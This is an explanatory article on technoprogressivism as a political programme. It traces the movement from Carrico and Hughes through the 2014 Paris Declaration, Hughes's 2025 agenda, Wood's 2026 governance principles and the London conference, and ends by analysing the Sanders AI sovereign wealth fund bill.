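# Technoprogressivism as a political programme: shared abundance, social democracy and opposition to technofascism

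## What technoprogressives believe and whom they oppose

Technoprogressivism is the view that technological progress and democratic social reform depend on each other. Its supporters want public authorities to regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, from gene therapies to chatbots. The word dates from the mid-2000s, when a handful of academics and writers used it in arguments about life extension and genetic engineering. Since 2025 the same circle has presented it as a general political programme for a time of fast AI progress and rising authoritarian government. The programme has two rivals. Accelerationists think technology should advance as fast as possible, led by private firms and with little regulation. Another camp, much of it on the left, mainly tries to slow technology down.

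The movement is small. Its main organisation is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a nonprofit think tank. James Hughes, a bioethicist and sociologist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, co-founded it in 2004 and directs it, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a London Futurists podcast episode. In IEET (2016), a letter to supporters, Hughes admitted that the institute had an agenda fit for a budget of millions but ran on a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year. Several of the movement's ideas now have backers in Congress and in state politics, though most of these backers do not use the word "technoprogressive".

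### Where the word came from

In 2004 Dale Carrico, then a doctoral student in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and a fellow of the IEET, objected to both labels in the quarrel between "transhumanists" and "Luddites". Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and improve their bodies and minds. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and their name has become an insult for anyone who resists a technology. *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (Carrico, 2004) argued that a person's view of embryo screening is a poor guide to their view of automation or AI, and that most people would take either label as an attack. Carrico suggested "bioconservative" and "tech-progressive" for the two broad tendencies, and expected many people to lean different ways on different questions.

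By June 2005 Carrico had changed the word to "technoprogressive" and built a politics on it in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, a long essay on his blog, Amor Mundi. He argues that technical progress without a fairer distribution of its costs, risks and benefits is not progress, but that fairness, education and wider rights are not enough either unless science and technology give people the means to put them into practice. By this standard, a drug that adds twenty healthy years is not progress if only people who can pay a million dollars get it, and a universal health service is not enough if it has nothing to offer against the diseases of old age.

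Carrico called for a basic income guarantee, a regular payment to every citizen, chiefly so that workers could leave bad jobs and therefore bargain for tolerable ones. He also wanted universal public healthcare, with an additional grant for people who choose to modify their bodies and equal respect for those who decline. He supported a democratic world federation with its own progressive taxes, because climate change and weapons cross borders and he thought only democratic government was legitimate. He proposed that the graver the harm scientists expect, the heavier the burden of proof should be on anyone who would impose it, and equally on anyone who would refuse to relieve it. Applying the rule to those who refuse to relieve harm answers a common complaint that cautious people forget the harm of doing nothing.

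*What is a Technoprogressive?* (Treder 2009), an article for the IEET, borrows a definition from Wikipedia that repeats almost word for word Carrico's 2004 sentence about costs, risks and benefits "fairly shared by the actual stakeholders". The institute's present definition, in the IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology*, is shorter. It holds that innovations can free people when democratic and transparent regulation makes them safe and effective and they are then available to everyone. This version is mostly about access and no longer covers, as Carrico's does, people burdened by a technology they never wanted, such as the neighbours of a noisy data centre.

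### From democratic transhumanism to a general programme

Hughes reached a similar position from inside the transhumanist movement. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) argued that biotechnology was adding a third axis to the economic and cultural axes of politics, with transhumanists at one end and "bio-Luddites" at the other. He thought the old axes would stay, though some futurists had hoped to leave left and right behind. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces one such alternative, "up wing" politics, to the futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 and published a manifesto for it in 1973. The problem for Hughes was that most transhumanists had until recently been libertarians, who want the smallest possible state, so the defenders of biotechnology had little to say about equality.

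Hughes told the left that a technology does not determine who controls it, and that anyone who rejects biotechnology because it comes from capitalist firms ought to reject every other modern technology too. To libertarians, he described problems that markets handle badly. He argued that governments have to act in advance to prevent the accidental destruction of the biosphere, because no insurance policy covers it, and that a public that sees no credible regulator will demand bans. He also argued that national health insurance should pay for making children healthier and cleverer, because voters will turn against such enhancements if only the rich can buy them. These shrewd arguments give libertarians reasons to put up with a welfare state, but not to value equality for its own sake. Hughes more or less knew this. He wrote that the best argument would be a proof that social democracy makes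 people better off than free markets do, but he did not think he had one.

He called the position "democratic transhumanism". By 2009 he preferred "technoprogressive", which he called a "much more elegant term" in an interview on the IEET's website. The change was partly a matter of audience. The institute's founders had kept "transhumanism" out of its name so that other intellectuals could take part without the movement's stigma. Ramez Naam, a novelist and IEET fellow, avoided the word for the same reason, as he explained in an exchange with Carrico that Carrico reprinted on Amor Mundi (2015). Naam thought "transhumanist" makes technologies seem weird when they will one day seem normal, as happened with "test tube babies".

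Hughes proposed a larger change in November 2016, days before the US presidential election. He wanted the institute to drop its scattered projects, which ranged from animal personhood to film criticism, and concentrate on building a technoprogressive political tendency. Other organisations now did much of the specialist work better. Futurists had meanwhile founded transhumanist parties, some of which had shrunk into personality cults, and this confirmed his suspicion that transhumanism was "far too limited to build a political project around". Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor whose donations had dominated futurist organisations, had also endorsed Donald Trump. Thiel shared the transhumanists' hopes for longer lives but evidently opposed Hughes on nearly everything else. The older name still survives. In Technoprogressive Hub's *Technoprogressive Worldbuilding*, a 2026 episode of the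 IEET's podcast, the hosts contrast Hughes's "democratic transhumanism" with an accelerationist, libertarian kind.

Carrico had left long before. On Amor Mundi (2009) he granted that he and Hughes wanted many of the same policies, and recalled sitting next to him on a 2005 panel about basic income. But he could not stand the transhumanist movement, which he called the "Robot Cult". He wrote that Hughes credited transhumanism with support for a basic income, though hardly any transhumanists shared it, and treated belief in a coming "Singularity", when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, as a fringe view, though most of them held some version of it. In a 2012 statement in the P2P Foundation's *Dale Carrico on Technoprogressive Politics*, he said he had abandoned the word "technoprogressive" because transhumanists were using it for public relations. He had also come to think that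 the word invited this. In his view, people can sensibly be for or against a particular drug or dam, but not technology in general, and a label that suggests otherwise reduces detailed political work to a badge of identity.

The P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism* sets out Carrico's wider objections, including two that any technoprogressive has to answer. The first is that talk of "enhancement" assumes people already agree on what counts as better, and so drifts towards eugenics. The second is that claiming change is accelerating beyond ordinary people's understanding gives experts an excuse to decide without them. Carrico's dismissal of advanced AI as a daydream has aged badly, but his complaint about the political company technoprogressives keep has held up better, since Hughes conceded a good part of it in 2016.

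### Social democracy and the voters it lost

The programme draws on social democracy, which keeps elections and markets but uses taxation, labour rights and universal public services to reduce inequality. Familiar examples are Sweden's Social Democrats and Britain's post-war Labour governments, with their public hospitals, pensions, unemployment insurance and strong trade unions. Social democrats differ from communists in accepting private business and from libertarians in not trusting it to share its gains voluntarily. In his 2002 case for social democracy, Hughes relied on the economist Amartya Sen to argue that real people, unlike the abstract free men of political theory, need healthcare and schooling before they can make much use of their liberty.

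In the IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* (2025), Hughes attributes the decline of social democratic parties to the breakup of a coalition between educated people who wanted social reform and blue-collar or insecure workers who wanted a larger share of the wealth. He argues that as the parties tied themselves more closely to the middle-class agenda, they adopted neoliberalism, meaning freer markets and less redistribution, and the workers went to the far right. He proposes a "militant class-first social democracy" that breaks up monopolies, taxes progressively and provides universal services.

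Hughes offers no election data for this, and he has given different explanations at other times. In 2002 he blamed the left's estrangement from technology, which he dated to the Second World War. He argued that the gas chambers and the atomic bomb discredited the old socialist faith in science, and that the environmental movement and the counterculture completed the break. In 2016 he wrote that the "Luddite Left" had offered an uninspiring future against the "bright but empty promises" of the right. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different remedies: redistribution for voters who left over wages and insecurity, and something to look forward to for those who left because the left had become gloomy. The 2025 programme promises both, which avoids the question of which cause mattered more.

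### Acceleration and slowing down

The best-known statement of accelerationism is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen credits markets and technology with nearly all of humanity's material gains and concludes that slowing AI costs lives. He calls a death "a form of murder" if it could have been prevented by an AI system that nobody was allowed to build. He lists sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle and degrowth, among others, under the heading "The Enemy". His "patron saints" include Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian futurist poet who praised war as hygiene in 1909 and later backed Mussolini. Critics continue to cite Marinetti's inclusion, though it is weak evidence of Andreessen's own politics. Andreessen also rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks "would turn people into zoo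 animals to be farmed by the state".

In a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in November 2023, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted that AI would eventually be able to do every job and that people would have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. He named no tax, fund or law that would pay for it. Hughes had already answered this sort of forecast in a passage that Carrico quoted in 2009. Hughes wrote that some "bourgeois" futurists expect technology to end scarcity with no need for public policy, whereas technoprogressives think collective action is needed to make sure that automation "liberates instead of impoverishes".

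Both sides accept that machines could produce a great deal, but they disagree about how the goods would reach people who no longer earn wages. Andreessen argues that technology lowers prices, so that any given income buys more. Lower prices help people with small incomes but not people with none. If a few firms own the machines, people with no income depend on tax-funded support, a public share in the firms, or the owners' generosity, and technoprogressives do not want to rely on generosity.

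People who want to slow economic growth or the development of AI share no single manifesto. They have quite different reasons, and it is largely their opponents who group them together. Advocates of degrowth want rich countries to plan a reduction in their production and energy use. People who fear a catastrophe from AI ask for something narrower. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of the most powerful systems. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres.

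Technoprogressives sometimes lump opponents of AI together with Luddites. The notes to an April 2026 episode of Technoprogressive Hub, the IEET's podcast, describe opposing AI as "Luddite, not technoprogressive", but acknowledge that the left may have to accept some Luddite positioning to win support for safety rules. Carrico had warned against this use of the word in 2004. He thought it disrespected the historical Luddites, who had good reason to fear for their livelihoods, and needlessly insulted living people who oppose one technology but rely on many others. Hughes is familiar with the people he criticises. Hughes (2021), in *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective*, recalled following Green politics closely since the German Greens first entered parliament in 1983. He also supports regulating AI. He calls the European Union's AI rules a good start and would add experiments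 with public ownership of the most powerful models. He disagrees with those who want to slow AI down over whether the aim should be less of the technology or more control over it.

Technoprogressives fear most that billionaire-led acceleration will lead to technofascism. This contested term refers to authoritarian, anti-democratic politics combined with advanced technology and the wealth of the technology industry.

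### Who uses the name

Few people call themselves technoprogressives. Hughes does, and so does David Wood, a pioneer of smartphone software who chairs the discussion group London Futurists and sits on the IEET's board. In the outline for a London Futurists talk, Wood lists "building a technoprogressive alliance" among the tasks ahead and warns that it will take compromises as well as principles. Matteo McDermant (also spelled MacDermant), a philosopher of technology at the University of New Mexico, studies labour organising among tech workers. On his Substack, Bread and Robots, he complains that many people take technoprogressivism to mean ordinary progressive principles applied to gadgets. He wants it to provide a whole philosophy of knowledge, but says he does not have one yet. The IEET and London Futurists planned a joint conference in London for September 2026. One question in London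 Futurists' invitation, *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, is how a "technoprogressive coalition" can grow.

Hughes and McDermant count Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, as allies because of their proposals. IEET (2026), a newsletter, lists these as universal basic income and services, progressive taxes, wider democratic control of AI, and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds whose returns can pay for services or dividends. In April 2026 Khanna told an audience at the National Press Club that he was an "AI democratist", rather than an accelerationist or a doomer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for 'New Social Contract' for AI* (2026). He did not support the data centre moratorium.

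Sorting people by their proposals can put an AI company on the technoprogressive side. In the same newsletter, Hughes and McDermant credit OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with "pushing for UBI and technoprogressive policies". An AI company may favour a basic income because it makes the public readier to accept automation on the company's terms, whereas Carrico wanted one so that workers could refuse such terms. Even if the monthly payments were identical, only Carrico's version would count as technoprogressive by his 2005 definition, because only his gives the people affected a say in how the technology develops.

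## The programme's own documents, 2014 to 2026

Three texts set out what technoprogressives want. The Technoprogressive Declaration, which a small group drafted in Paris in November 2014, is a page of principles. Hughes's "The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism", published in 2025, is closer to a party platform. In July 2026 Wood posted a list of commitments that he thinks any system of government should meet, and it is mostly a set of tests for other people's policies.

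### The Paris Declaration

The drafters met on a Friday night during TransVision, a transhumanist conference. *Technoprogressive Declaration* (2014), which Hughes posted the next day, lists them as Hughes, Wood, members of the French Transhumanist Association (known as Technoprog) and Amon Twyman, who organised a futurist group called Zero State. They started from the claim that the world is "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and that emerging technologies could make it much better or much worse. They wrote that freeing humanity from its constraints takes both technological progress and democracy.

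They expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created while old people lived longer, so they called for a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong access to education for everyone. They wanted far more public research into slowing ageing, treatments open to all, and quicker approval for drugs and medical devices. They also denied any distinction between therapy and enhancement. On that view, a pill that sharpens a healthy person's memory has as good a claim on public money as one that treats dementia, but they did not say how a health service with a fixed budget should choose between the two.

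Much of the remaining text is about allies. The drafters hoped to build solidarity with organisations of workers and the unemployed, and with movements for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual and gender minorities, and digital rights. Self-determination was to be the common ground, since someone who already defends access to contraception has a reason to defend genetic choice. This argument works less well for disability rights, which the drafters approached through "assistive and curative technologies", because many disability activists object to the idea that they need curing. The drafters also promised to work with people trying to reduce existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and to seek rights for "all persons, human or not".

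IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015) lists seven organisations and 56 individuals who had signed by January 2015. The individuals included the philosophers Russell Blackford and Susan Schneider, the sociologist Steve Fuller, and Natasha Vita-More, who chaired the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. All seven organisations were futurist or transhumanist, and none was a trade union, disability organisation or reproductive rights group, so the hoped-for alliances had not yet formed. Academic interest was slight too. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, a scholarly website, reprinted the text and published two comments on it, each two pages long.

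The Declaration was written when its drafters could take elections and courts for granted. It does not mention taxes, companies, political opponents or authoritarianism, although at least one drafter had authoritarianism in mind. In *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, written within days of the meeting, Twyman (2014) said that technoprogressivism opposes "all forms of authoritarianism". He also hoped to get beyond the politics of left and right where possible, and praised a talk in which Hughes had stressed what libertarians and communitarians have in common.

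At the 2017 TransVision in Brussels, participants recommitted to the 2014 Declaration and added clarifications, which Wood published on his blog, dw2blog. They specified that democracy needs a free press, an independent judiciary and peaceful transfers of power. They also asked for regulation that is "adaptive and agile", and qualified the Declaration's attack on toil by adding that hard work can benefit both the worker and society.

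### Hughes's essay of 2025

After the US election of November 2024, Hughes began developing a policy agenda with Eli Zupnick, a political consultant. Writing for the IEET, Hughes says that technoprogressives can help defeat fascism if they offer an attractive picture of what comes after it, and that this means combining three threads.

The first thread is the redistributive, class-first social democracy that Hughes hopes will win back workers from the far right. The second is to treat emerging technologies as present political issues. Hughes thinks the old social democratic strategy no longer fits a world where anti-ageing medicine could increase the number of pensioners, or keep them healthy enough to cost less, and where AI and engineered weapons cross borders. The third, taken from the abundance agenda, is a return to big public projects and the regulatory reforms needed to finish them.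 The abundance agenda argues that progressives should remove the barriers to building housing, energy and transport.

From the threads he derives six policy areas:

- **Income and work.** Hughes wants a small basic income that grows over time, along with retraining, public job programmes such as a Green New Deal, and labour rights that give workers a say in how employers automate their jobs.
- **AI governance.** He argues that language models were built on the labour of billions of people, who therefore deserve some control over them and a share of the profits.
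- **Digital democracy.** This covers science education, fast internet for everyone, privacy law, limits on media monopolies, and online tools for deliberation and voting.
- **Biotechnology.** He would fund anti-ageing research, loosen clinical regulation, and use universal healthcare to distribute the results.
- **Science and industrial policy.** Tax credits, grants and public-private partnerships would support what he calls "moonshot" projects, on the model of American spending after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.
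- **Sustainable technology.** Hughes supports nuclear and fusion power as well as wind and solar, and wants research into carbon capture and into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

He gives no costs or order of priority. He says each policy has radical and reformist versions, and that technoprogressives may accept some and reject others. That makes the list easy to agree with, but it would be hard to govern from because a finance minister would have to decide whether the basic income or the fusion research comes first.

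The largest change since 2014 is the opposition to fascism, which Hughes now describes as destroying the political order that followed the Second World War. He admits that the authoritarian threat was not yet clear when the movement met in Paris. He also adds policy instruments that the Declaration lacked, among them antitrust law, progressive taxation and public ownership. Drug law reform, disability rights, sexual minorities and non-human persons, all causes in the Declaration, appear in none of the six areas, though Hughes reprinted the full Declaration below his essay.

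### Does building things weaken strongmen?

The third thread depends on Hughes's claim that people lost faith in elected government because it had become gridlocked, and that support for strongmen grew as a result. The alliance between Trump and Musk then convinced many that bold billionaires who ignore the law can at least destroy things. According to this argument, if democratic governments complete large projects that people can see and use, fewer voters will want a leader who promises to discard the rules.

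Hughes cites no research for any of these steps. His best example of delivery is China. He praises its progress with renewable energy, high-speed rail and electric vehicles and tells the democracies to catch up. But China is a one-party state, so its railways are evidence that a government can build without competitive elections, and they may well make authoritarian rule more attractive.

In *Highway to Hitler*, the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German voting in November 1933 and August 1934, when the Nazis were already in power and had begun to build motorways. Opposition to the regime fell faster where construction was under way. The votes were far from free, but the difference between places still suggests that visible public works win political support for whoever is in power.

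Studies of the effects of government cuts offer Hughes more support. Thiemo Fetzer, another economist, found in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* that after Britain began cutting welfare in 2010, support for the right-wing UK Independence Party rose most in the districts with the deepest cuts. This is decent evidence for the first thread, since these voters had lost benefits, but it says little about the political effects of failing to build railways.

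The closest thing to a direct test of the theory took place in the United States. Congress passed a very large infrastructure law in 2021, under Joe Biden, and voters returned Trump to office in 2024. Supporters of the abundance agenda answer that voters had seen almost nothing from the law by then. A broadband programme worth about $42 billion, for example, had yet to connect a home. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because supporters can blame any defeat on slow delivery.

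After the US elections of November 2026, Hughes and Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, said on their podcast, in *Tech Right*, that the results were a major setback for the technology industry's conservative wing. They traced public resistance to AI to worries about jobs, failing institutions and monopolies. If they are right, the billionaires' allies lost ground because people disliked what they were doing, and no technoprogressive moonshot had to succeed first. It is plausible that governments which cannot build anything help demagogues, but there is little evidence so far for the stronger claim that building will defeat authoritarianism.

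### Wood's checklist

In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, on dw2 (2026), Wood looks for principles that people of almost any culture or political outlook could adopt. He recognises that such agreement usually commits them to nothing, because everyone can read a slogan like "Be fair to everyone" in their own way, and he hopes that his principles "could have real teeth". He describes them as a "design checklist" for judging institutions, technologies and policies, and says that they are neither legislation nor a complete political programme.

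He begins with two premises, one for each half of the word "technoprogressive". The first is that technology expands what is possible, and the second is that institutions determine how much of it people can achieve safely and fairly. He then lists 28 principles in three groups. Group A has seven, about whose interests count and what technology is for. They include protecting anyone who wants to keep living from involuntary death, treating no group as expendable, and sharing the gains of progress widely. Group B has eight, about honest knowledge. Under these, decision-makers should disclose conflicts of interest, protect whistleblowers, state their forecasts in advance and change course when the forecasts fail. Group C has thirteen, about power and risk, and three of them matter most politically.

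In C3, "Renew the foundations of accountable governance", Wood warns against assuming that the economic, technological, demographic and social conditions behind effective government will last. Changes in these conditions may weaken accountability, legitimacy, expertise, civic participation, public revenue, or the ability of other groups to stand up to the powerful. Where there is such a risk, Wood says people should develop replacements or supplements while existing institutions still have the authority, money, expertise and public support to establish them. If they wait until government has deteriorated, renewal may be far harder or impossible. He wants the work divided among identifiable bodies with the means and legitimacy to act, such as governments, legislatures, civil society, organised labour, professional associations and new public-interest institutions, rather than left to "society"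 in the abstract. Each proposal should also specify its funding, how its independence will be protected, and the powers or incentives that would let it overcome resistance.

A basic income funded by taxes on wages would fail C3 if AI reduced the total wage bill, because revenue would fall just as more people came to depend on the payment. Wood suggests moving taxation towards capital gains, monopoly profits, land and scarce computing power, or relying on returns from public ownership.

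In C5, "Resist effectively irreversible concentrations of power", Wood observes that emerging technologies can concentrate capability and control to an unprecedented degree. He argues that any arrangement that would become extremely difficult to challenge, reverse or escape should therefore face "an exceptionally high burden of proof". This applies to governments as well as to a company with an unrivalled AI system. Hughes wants the most powerful AI to become a public utility, and under C5 he would have to show that an elected strongman who inherited the utility could not use it to stay in power for good. Wood does not say who would judge whether the proof was good enough.

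C6 is "Prefer corrigibility, reversibility, and contestability" (corrigibility means openness to correction). When uncertainty is high, Wood prefers measures that people can monitor, correct, halt or reverse. He would also avoid unnecessary monopoly in government wherever feasible. If special interests capture an institution, or it stops working, he wants rival analyses, institutions and approaches to be able to emerge, provided that someone still manages systemic risks and unavoidable harms to outsiders. This principle is in tension with Hughes's third thread, because a government cannot easily reverse a half-built railway, and abundance advocates often want to reduce the opportunities to contest a project.

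Wood never uses the word "fascism" in his text and mentions strongmen only once, in a list of discredited candidates for power that also includes elected politicians, experts and markets. In a related essay on dw2blog (2026), he says he wants a foundation that people with very different worldviews can endorse "for different reasons". Hughes names his opponents and wants to disempower them, whereas Wood asks how opponents of change might "become allies rather than spoilers". Wood concedes that the organisations with the most capable technology may ignore his framework. A movement can need both approaches, but it will eventually have to decide whether to include billionaires.

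### Where the programme pulls against itself

Hughes wants governments to loosen clinical rules, "especially for enhancement and longevity therapies", and to govern AI strictly. Wood's principles can reconcile these positions. He would require more caution as the possible harm becomes larger, harder to reverse or more uncertain, and would demand evidence of safety at the design stage for anything that could cause a catastrophe. An unsafe drug mostly hurts the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it, whereas an escaped pathogen or an uncontrollable AI could hurt everyone.

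That works well for extreme cases but rather badly for those in between. Much of the European Union's AI law, which Hughes supports, concerns everyday uses such as sorting job applications, where mistakes are no more permanent than a drug's side effects. A program that reads X-rays is both a medical device, which he wants approved sooner, and an AI system, which he wants regulated more. Enhancement is also a strange place to relax the rules first, because a healthy person has no disease whose relief could make up for the side effects.

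The documents' position on work has changed more than once. The 2014 drafters wanted to free everyone from toil. In a podcast interview about the Declaration, excerpted in Futurist Gerd's *Great Podcast*, Hughes said that longer holidays and a 35-hour or 30-hour week would ease the transition, but that a shrinking number of taxpayers would eventually force a new settlement based on a basic income. By 2025 he was accommodating progressive economists who still believe in full employment, with retraining and green jobs. A year later, in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) listed full employment and redistribution among the "20th-century paradigms" in which the left is stuck, although redistribution had been the first thread of his own essay.

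In the 2025 essay he connects the two goals by arguing that any rights workers win "will accelerate automation", presumably because they make labour more expensive relative to machines, and that this will hasten the need for a basic income. The economics is reasonable, but it makes a bleak pitch to a trade union, since members would be fighting for gains that will eliminate some of their jobs and trusting that the income will arrive in time. His basic income starts small, so it would not replace a lost wage for years.

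The third difficulty is that welfare states depend on national taxes and national rules about who belongs, yet Hughes also says that AI, bioweapons and nuclear weapons require stronger transnational institutions. He doesn't propose one in any of his six policy areas, though he does ask for international governance of research into large-scale climate interventions. National welfare and transnational institutions may also appeal to different voters. Hughes hopes to win workers back from a nationalist far right, while a May 2026 IEET newsletter advertised a talk in which he would make the "Moral Case for Post-Nationalism". Wood would have decisions made close to the people they affect unless the consequences spread further. He lists as unresolved the conflicts between local control and global catastrophic risk, and between protecting dissent and distrusting disinformation.

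### The London conference

The May newsletter had invited people to London to "chart a global technoprogressive policy agenda". The conference took place on 19 and 20 September 2026 at London South Bank University. Hughes counted 140 people, while the London Futurists event page shows 160. Four of the 2014 signatories were on the programme or running it: Hughes, Wood, and Marc Roux and Didier Coeurnelle of the French association. Most speakers came from outside this group, including the journalist Paul Mason, the economist Steve Keen, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz and Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI.

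Rehman's presence is notable because Hughes used his address to repeat his old complaint that the left is gloomy and wary of technology. He now called this the "Luddite trap" and proposed "democratized abundance" as the way out. He also described Silicon Valley as the source of a slow coup against democratic government, naming Thiel, Andreessen and Musk. As in 2002, he refused to blame the technology, and he said that democracies could redesign the same tools for their own use. The practical agenda was to fight technofascism, make advanced AI a public utility, introduce a basic income, fund longer healthy lives and protect bodily autonomy. The last of these was a 2014 theme that had moved down the list in 2025.

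Hughes and McDermant had worked out this agenda over the summer, before the London meeting. The schedule included half an hour for the audience to discuss which policies and strategies to prioritise. London Futurists had also suggested "The Technoprogressive Declaration, 12 years later" as a theme for speakers, but no talk in the programme had that title. In his October account for the IEET, Hughes called the conversations "very encouraging" and reported no new declaration or vote on policy.

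He did announce that the organisers are releasing videos of the talks and considering a second conference in Scotland in 2027. The institute is also looking for authors for a handbook on fifty policy topics, from clinical trials to basic income. Each chapter will be about 3,000 words long, and its longest part will cover "Immediate & Aspirational Policy Ideas".

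## A public share in AI companies: the Sanders wealth fund bill

Hughes and McDermant want sovereign wealth funds to share out the gains from AI, but the movement's documents do not say how big a fund should be or how it would get its assets. On 18 June 2026, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would put half the stock of every large AI company into a publicly owned fund. Sanders does not call himself a technoprogressive, though he told reporters that day, "I'm not a Luddite" (Munis 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*).

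### How a company would hand over half its stock

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to any corporation or partnership whose AI business brings in more than $200 million a year in gross receipts (sales before costs). Four kinds of business count as AI business: AI data centres, the chips and computers that go into them, "advanced robotics", and the development or sale of AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

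These definitions cover far more than chatbot makers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies affected. "Advanced robotics" includes any machine that uses AI to do commercial or industrial work partly on its own, so a manufacturer of self-steering tractors would probably qualify.

A company would pay in newly issued shares. If it has 100 shares, it issues another 100 and gives them to the Treasury, which then owns half of the 200. The existing shareholders keep their shares, but each share now represents half as much of the company. No cash changes hands, and gross receipts only determine which companies have to pay. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, a critique from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is therefore wrong to describe the bill as a levy on gross receipts that would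 use up money the laboratories need for research.

The bill could still discourage investment in another way. Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but whenever a company later issues shares, even to its own staff, it must give the fund an equal number. If a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from a new investor, it is then worth $110 billion. The fund must still own half, or $55 billion, and the investor will want a stake worth $10 billion. That leaves $45 billion for the older private owners, who had $50 billion before. AI companies raise a lot of money, and each dollar raised would cost these owners fifty cents.

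The full obligation also takes effect at once when a company crosses the threshold, so a company with AI sales of $199 million owes nothing, while one with $201 million gives up half its stock. Founders would have good reason to keep sales just below the threshold or to start their companies in another country. The bill tries to stop American companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax, but it would be hard to make a firm founded in Singapore issue shares to the US Treasury. A rate that rose with size would reduce the problem.

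Companies that combine AI with other business would have 90 days to split in two. The AI company could not run, finance or belong to any other kind of business, or share directors with one. The fund would own half of the AI company and no part of the other company.

### Who would vote the shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The fund would receive half of every class of stock, including the shares with extra votes that let some founders control their companies, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not pass one if all the private shareholders opposed it.

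The commission would also elect as many directors to each board as its shares allow. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would not be required to pursue profit, which is unusual for an investment fund meant to finance spending. The bill would protect them from lawsuits when they pursue the required goals at the other shareholders' expense.

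The president would appoint the seven commissioners to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. Three seats are for people with experience of managing large funds, AI and privacy, one is for a representative of labour, and one is for public safety or national security. The official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says that the president would choose from "bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would supply the names for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. They would have to consult senior members of the minority party on five of the seats, but would not need their agreement. A party that held the White House and both chambers would therefore control every list, though no more than four commissioners could belong to it. The president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty,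 or malfeasance", but a determined president might not respect that limit.

Wood's principles would require an exceptionally strong justification for giving a single body half the votes in every major AI company. Sanders would answer that a few billionaires already hold this power and that voters cannot remove them. His press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

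One clause of the bill makes that harder by forbidding the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, presumably to stop the government from running the industry as a cartel. But commissioners who thought a new system was too dangerous to train would want to vote for a delay at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. Any of the three could object that this was coordination, while a vote for delay at only one would help the other two.

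### Does the public already own AI?

Sanders argues that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth". The bill calls AI a public resource because its value comes from the books, songs, computer code and conversations of many generations. It says a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" these. The official summary quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that companies trained their models on the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". Hughes made much the same argument in his 2025 essay.

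The factual claim is right, since nobody could have built a language model without an enormous amount of human writing. It is much harder to justify giving the public half of Nvidia's stock on that basis. If the companies stole people's work, they owe damages to those people, wherever they live. Under the bill, an American baby could receive $1,000 a year, while a Nigerian novelist whose books went into the training data would get nothing. Drug companies also depend on two centuries of other people's chemistry, and few people conclude from this that the public should own half of Pfizer. The argument is weaker still for chip and robot manufacturers, which depend on the world's songs and conversations only indirectly, if at all.

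Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a related objection in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, noting that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. That is true, but public ownership of oil was a political decision. In Texas, by contrast, much of the oil belongs to whoever owns the land above it. Congress could likewise decide that large AI companies owe the public a share, but it would have to justify that decision by its effects, as with any other tax.

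A better defence, which holds whether or not anybody stole anything, is Wood's suggestion that returns from public ownership could replace taxes on wages if AI moved income from workers to the owners of machines.

### What the fund would pay

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at the valuations of June 2026 and could pay out 5% a year. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The libertarian magazine Reason gave a figure twelve times too high in its headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and require a fund of about $82 trillion, nearly six times the estimated value of all the companies in question.

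| Publicly owned assets | Value | Paid out each year | Per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
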